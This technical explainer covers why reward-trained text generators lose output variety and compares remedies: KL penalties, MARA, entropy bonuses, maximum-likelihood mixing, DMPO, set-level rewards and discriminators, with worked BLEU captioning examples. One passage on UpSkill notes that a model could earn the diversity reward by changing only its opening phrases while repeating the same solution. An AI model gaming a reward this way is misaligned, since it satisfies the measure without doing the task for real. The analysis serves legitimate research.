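A generator trained on a score can lose variety because of its objective, its updates or its reward, and each cause has its own remedies. Changing the objective can make a varied generator score best under it. Better updates can preserve variety that the objective already allows. Changing the reward can lower a sentence's score when the generator keeps repeating it.

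### The best generator under a KL penalty

The most common change to the objective is a KL penalty, usually with the pretrained generator as the reference model. If ref(y) is the reference model's probability of a sentence and β is the strength of the penalty, training maximizes

J_β = Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log(p(y) / ref(y))

The best generator has the probabilities

G(y) = ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

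where Z is a constant that makes them sum to 1. To see why, solve this formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(G(y)/ref(y)) + β log Z, and substitute it into the objective. The terms with ref(y) cancel, leaving

J_β = β log Z − β Σ p(y) log(p(y) / G(y))

The same identity appears in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026). The last sum is the KL divergence between p and G, which is zero only when the two are equal, so G is the only optimum. Without the penalty, the expected reward is linear in the sentence probabilities, so every mixture of top-scoring sentences is optimal.

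Suppose the reference model can produce only two sentences, each with a probability of 0.5. "A man riding a wave on a surfboard" has a BLEU of 1, and "a man riding a wave on a bench" has a BLEU of 0.946.

| β | Surfboard caption | Bench caption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 0.001 | almost 1 | 3 × 10⁻²⁴ |

The bench caption still has a nonzero probability in both cases, but with β at 0.001, a common setting for language models, the generator would write it about once in 4 × 10²³ attempts.

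### Two definitions of collapse

Researchers disagree about whether a KL penalty prevents collapse. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, prove that it does. They train a generator to write faulty steps in mathematical solutions, while a judge learns to catch them. Their proof relies on the exponential in the formula for G, which is never zero. If the reference model gives every output a positive probability, the optimal generator therefore does too. They conclude that it cannot become deterministic.

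They also note that G concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs as β approaches zero, and their settings are close to that limit. Their KL penalty and entropy bonus each have a weight of 0.01, and together they act like a β of 0.02 on differences in reward. An error earns 1 if the judge misses it and 0 if the judge catches it. If a missed error and a caught error are equally likely under the reference model and the judge stays fixed, the optimal generator writes the missed one about 5 × 10²¹ times as often.

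The opposite conclusion comes from GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They count a generator as varied only if every high-reward output has a high probability. To test this, they compare two outputs under G, where Z cancels:

log(G(y₁)/G(y₂)) = log(ref(y₁)/ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

With a β of 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward output about 3 × 10⁴³ times as likely under G as another output that had the same probability under the reference model. When two outputs have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities under G is the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. A correct answer that was a thousand times rarer than another with the same reward before training should therefore remain a thousand times rarer.

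Both results are correct, because they define collapse differently. A probability above zero is too weak a standard for text, since any softmax generator would meet it, even one whose samples are all the same caption. The stricter definition is closer to what a reader of the samples would notice. The optimum is narrow only under certain conditions, however, and the abstract of the 2026 conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* says only that common settings "tend to" produce it.

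PG-BLEU would have been a favorable case for the penalty. Thousands of captions tie for the maximum score, and with a small β the optimal generator would write them in the same proportions as the pretrained model does. Its outputs would therefore be varied if the pretrained model spread its probability over many of those captions.

When rewards are unequal, β determines which output is more common. Suppose the pretrained model writes the bench caption nine times as often as the surfboard caption. The two are equally likely under G when β is 0.054 / log 9, or about 0.025. The perfect surfboard caption becomes more common than the flawed bench caption once the penalty is weaker than that.

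### Giving every good output the same weight

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a small change to the reward, called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). Within each batch, it considers the outputs that score above a threshold and picks the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, z. Every output above the threshold then gets the reward

r̄(y) = r(z) + β (log ref(z) − log ref(y))

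Substituting this into G cancels ref(y), so all good outputs get the same weight. If one perfect caption is nine times as likely as another under the reference model and β is 0.1, the reward for the less likely one rises from 1 to 1.22.

They first tested this by asking Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for either answer. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended with the model giving only one answer, usually 1, which it had preferred before training. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often.

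The formula for the optimum cannot fully explain the ordinary runs. With tied rewards, it keeps the original ratio of 1s to 2s, so it would never favor the number less likely at the start, yet some runs settled on 2. A more likely cause is random drift during the updates, which the 2025 planning study also found among equally valid routes.

A second test used a reward model and prompts from real chatbot conversations. The comparison method, RLOO, is a policy gradient that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt.

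| Training | Training reward | Reward from another model | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 |
| MARA | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 |

Training with MARA gave a slightly lower training reward, but more varied wording and a better score from a reward model not used in training. It did not restore the variety of meaning lost in training. In a drug-design test, GX-Chen and colleagues found about 4% more distinct high-scoring molecules with MARA (6,834 against 6,569), but the molecules as a whole were no more different from one another.

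Giving every perfect string equal weight could do harm when BLEU is computed against a corpus. Of the 17 perfect strings in the three-caption corpus, 14 are fragments, so MARA with a threshold of 1 would train the generator toward writing fragments 82% of the time. An ordinary KL penalty would keep fragments as rare, relative to whole captions, as they were in the pretrained model's output.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces collapse to the objective, and regards a KL penalty as merely opposing that objective. The paper instead divides each reward by the output's probability. This resembles q(y)/p(y), the reward that makes REINFORCE equivalent to maximum likelihood, but with the score in place of the human frequency q(y). The generator therefore learns to produce each output with probability proportional to its score. For text,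 this would be dangerous without a KL penalty. A 10,000-word vocabulary allows 10²⁰ five-word strings, and most earn about 0.08 under smoothed BLEU, so together they would get far more probability than the good captions.

### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus adds c times the generator's entropy to the objective. Up to a constant, this equals a KL penalty toward a uniform distribution over all strings, so the optimal probabilities are proportional to exp(r(y)/c). Perfect captions with equal reward are then equally likely, however rare they were in the pretrained model.

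The bonus has to be small because nearly all strings are gibberish. Suppose 10,000 captions score 1 and almost all of the 10⁴⁰ ten-word strings score 0. For the captions to get half the total probability, 10⁴ · exp(1/c) must equal 10⁴⁰, which makes c about 0.012. With any larger c, gibberish would get more than half. But at 0.012, a sentence that scores 0.9 is about 4,000 times less likely than a perfect one. The bonus can spread probability evenly over the perfect strings, but it leaves little for good sentences that score slightly lower.

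*PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding an entropy term has not notably improved large language models, and attributes this to the enormous number of possible responses. Training starts from a pretrained model and in practice never reaches the theoretical optimum, so a small entropy bonus may still slow the loss of variety.

### The cost of a stronger penalty

A larger β keeps the generator closer to its original variety but also limits how much it can improve. Lu, Huang and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with GRPO and raised β, the KL coefficient, from 0.001 to 0.04. The higher value delayed collapse but lowered accuracy. Because they define collapse as a drop in accuracy during long training, this result doesn't show whether the higher value preserved variety.

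*ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of penalty coefficients. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B until its accuracy on competition problems peaked, then continued training with the peak model as the reference. Without a penalty, accuracy fell even though the training reward kept rising. Coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the fall. A coefficient of 1 prevented it but also stopped the model from improving.

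A small penalty does little partly because it barely lowers the reward when the generator drops some good sentences. The usual penalty, the reverse KL divergence, averages over the generator's own text. If the reference model writes two captions equally often and the generator writes only one, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69. With a penalty weight β of 0.001, losing half the captions lowers the reward by only 0.0007. Even if the generator always writes one caption to which the reference model gives a probability of 10⁻¹⁷, the reward falls by only 0.039, far less than the 0.43 in BLEU that a pretrained caption generator could gain by copying.

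The forward KL divergence averages over the reference model's text instead, and it is infinite if the generator gives either of the two captions zero probability. In the competition tests, raising β reduced the reverse divergence much more than the forward one. Huang, Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the trained model was still losing solutions that the reference model could find.

The way a program computes the penalty also matters. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that common implementations do not follow the gradient of the intended objective. A program can estimate the divergence from a sampled sentence y as log(p(y)/ref(y)). If the program adds this estimate to the loss and differentiates it, the estimate's average gradient is E[∇log p(y)], which is zero for the same reason that a constant baseline has no average effect. The penalty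 then adds noise without restraining the generator, and several training runs that used it this way became unstable. Subtracting the same estimate from the reward gives the correct gradient, and runs that did this were stable and produced better models.

GRPO usually estimates the penalty differently, but the average gradient of that estimate is also wrong for the reverse divergence. For each next token, the average gradient matches that of the forward divergence, so the penalty in effect trains the generator to imitate the reference model's next-token probabilities.

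### Mixing in maximum likelihood

Training on human text alongside the reward has a similar effect. If q(y) is the share of sentence y in the human data and λ is the weight of the maximum likelihood term, the combined objective is

J_mix = Σ p(y) r(y) + λ Σ q(y) log p(y)

At the optimum, a slight increase in any used sentence's probability must bring the same benefit, Λ. This gives r(y) + λ q(y)/p(y) = Λ, and therefore

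p(y) = λ q(y) / (Λ − r(y))

GX-Chen and colleagues derive the same form for a forward KL penalty, with the reference model in place of the human data. This form lowers the probability of an output with slightly less reward much less than G does. Suppose the surfboard and bench captions are equally common in the human data, and BLEU, computed against separate references, is 1 for the surfboard caption and 0.946 for the bench caption. With λ at 0.001, the bench caption has a probability of about 0.009. With a reverse KL penalty of the same strength, it had a probability of 3 × 10⁻²⁴.

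For PG-BLEU, if the same captions serve as training examples and as BLEU references, only a generator that has memorized the training set maximizes both parts of the objective. Any positive λ therefore rules out both the single repeated caption and the broken-off fragments without reducing expected reward.

A small λ may be too weak to counter drift in a training run of ordinary length. The two terms can also conflict when captions have to score well on new photographs. For instance, in Wang and Chan's video-game example, more weight on CIDEr made the captions more accurate but less varied.

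More variety does not always help. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that a reverse penalty worked better than a forward one when training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, probably because the forward penalty kept entropy higher than the task required.

Examples can also come from an earlier version of the model. Huang, Wu and colleagues added one correct answer from the reference model to every group of sampled answers. This kept accuracy from falling where KL penalties had failed, but it required generating extra answers and discarding the incorrect ones. They mainly measured accuracy, so the experiment is better evidence for stable training than for varied outputs.

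### Matching a target distribution

Another approach is to specify how probability should be divided among good outputs and train the generator to match that division. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, do this within each group of answers to a prompt. Answer i gets a target share tᵢ based on its reward. The model's own share sᵢ depends on ℓᵢ, its average log-probability per token for that answer:

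tᵢ = exp(rᵢ/α) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/α)

sᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

The method, DMPO, adds the average squared difference between these shares to the GRPO loss. If three answers get rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and α is 1, the two good answers have equal target shares of 0.42, but the answer with zero reward still has a target share of 0.16.

DMPO and GRPO were each used to train a 7-billion-parameter model on visual optimization problems, such as finding a short route through a set of cities. Valid solutions were scored against a conventional solver's result, and invalid ones scored zero. DMPO reached an average quality of 43.1%, compared with 38.4% for GRPO, and produced valid solutions 61.9% of the time, compared with 55.7%. In a similar comparison on mathematics problems, DMPO reached 44.5% accuracy and GRPO reached 42.5%.

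The main objection to DMPO is that it compares only the answers the model has just sampled. If all the answers are the same sentence, the target shares and the model's shares are all equal, so the added loss is zero. DMPO may therefore slow a collapse, but it cannot reverse a complete one. The main results also measure the quality of solutions, not their variety. The DMPO-trained model even had lower token entropy than the GRPO-trained model, and Li, Li and colleagues interpret this as more confident reasoning.

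The DMPO paper blames collapse on the reverse KL divergence, arguing that it favors one good region of outputs while the forward divergence would cover all of them. GX-Chen and colleagues disagree. If a model is flexible enough to match the target exactly, both divergences have the same minimum, so the shape of the target matters more than the direction of the divergence. The DMPO derivation supports this objection. In it, ordinary reward training has a target that puts all its probability on the best answer, and matching that target in either direction would produce only that answer.

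### Reducing drift in the updates

Random drift can reduce variety even when the objective is good. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied this drift for rewards of 0 and 1 in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*. An ideal update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay the same. Sampling errors change these relative probabilities, as they did in the path-finding task. The paper proves that, under a condition on how entropy changes between updates, these errors lower the expected entropy even when the average update is zero.

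The result holds even if every answer earns −1. This reward usually increases entropy by making common answers less likely. Occasionally, though, the model samples a rare answer and makes it rarer still, which reduces entropy. In theory, these drops are infrequent but large enough to outweigh the more common increases, and the experiment showed such drops.

Conditional KL penalizes changes in the relative proportions of correct answers but leaves the model freer to move probability from wrong answers to right ones. The paper that proposes it reports that this preserves variety while restraining reward less than an ordinary KL penalty does. The paper also outlines an extension to rewards between 0 and 1, which BLEU would require.

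Larger batches also reduce drift, as does subtracting the average reward when captions have equal rewards. Larger batches require more computation, and neither method restores a caption that the generator has stopped producing.

### Scoring a set of outputs

A reward computed over a whole set of outputs can penalize repetition across samples, which BLEU can't. Suppose the generator writes caption A with probability p and caption B otherwise, and the reward subtracts w whenever two independent samples are identical. The expected penalty is w(p² + (1 − p)²), which is w if the generator always writes the same caption and w/2 if it writes each half the time. This makes the objective nonlinear in the sentence probabilities, so different mixtures of equally good captions no longer all earn the same expected reward.

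Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, reward variety by adding a label such as "Strategy 3" to the prompt. For each token, the additional reward is

log p(token | prompt, label, earlier tokens) − log p(token | prompt, earlier tokens)

The second probability is an average over all the labels. With five labels, a token that the model would write under only one label gets a reward of log 5, or about 1.61. A token that is equally likely under every label gets zero. At test time, the model generates one output under each label, so the outputs should differ.

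Three models were trained on 2,000 grade-school mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of problems solved at least once in several attempts rose by an average of 3.4%, and accuracy on single attempts did not fall. Llama-3.1-8B also improved, but a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got worse.

The reward measures how much the label changes the text, whether or not the solution method changes. A model could earn part of it by beginning one answer with "Certainly!" and another with "Sure!", then giving the same solution in both. The reward for correct answers discourages nonsense, but it does not distinguish a new method from new phrasing.

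Another approach is to reward the model if at least one of k attempts is correct. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability u, the expected reward is 1 − (1 − u)ᵏ. This is highest when u is 1, so a model that always gives the same correct answer still earns the maximum. Compared with rewarding a single attempt, this reward multiplies the update by k(1 − u)ᵏ⁻¹, which is 0.0625 for eight attempts and a success rate of 0.5. Training therefore changes the model less on prompts it already answers well, which preserves existing variety for longer.

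In the optimization tests by Li, Li and colleagues, models trained with two versions of this reward produced valid solutions 56.0% and 62.7% of the time, compared with 55.7% for GRPO. But their average solution quality was lower, at 33.3% and 34.8%, compared with 38.4% for GRPO.

### A discriminator that keeps learning

Replacing BLEU with a discriminator can also make repetition less rewarding. If it sees equal amounts of human and generated text, a perfect discriminator estimates the probability that a sentence is human as

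D(y) = q(y) / (q(y) + p(y))

Suppose a caption makes up one ten-thousandth of the human data and the generator writes only that caption. The discriminator's score for it falls to about 0.0001, while BLEU would still give it 1. If the generator then produced a human caption it had never written before, the discriminator would give that caption 1.

If humans write captions A and B equally often, this can restore the balance. When the generator writes A 90% of the time, A scores 0.36 and B scores 0.83, so the next update favors B. When it writes each half the time, both score 0.5 and the update favors neither.

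In practice, generators trained this way still lost variety. SeqGAN had a higher Self-BLEU than maximum likelihood on both captions and news. This is partly because the discriminator scores sentences one at a time and stays fixed between its own updates, so the generator again does best by writing only the highest-scoring sentence. In the example, a generator that trained too long against the same discriminator would switch from mostly A to mostly B. The discriminator would then lower B's score, and the generator could switch back. Its output would change over time but have little variety at any one moment.

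Real discriminators are also far from perfect. Most human sentences occur only once in the training data, so a discriminator can't learn their frequencies by counting and instead scores sentences on how human their wording looks. A common, fluent sentence can therefore keep a high score even if the generator repeats it somewhat too often. The generator also can't learn that a sentence missing from its output would score well until it produces that sentence.

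These problems do not always cause collapse. ScratchGAN, which used large batches and a reward for each word, avoided it in all 50 runs. Ordinary gradient methods can also cycle or diverge when two networks train against each other. To guard against cycling, Juneja and colleagues trained the judge on errors from both current and earlier versions of the generator, so that it would still detect an old error if the generator returned to it. The errors they printed progressed from a simple miscount after 500 steps to a subtle mistake in averaging probabilities after 3,000, but they did not measure how varied the errors were at any one stage.
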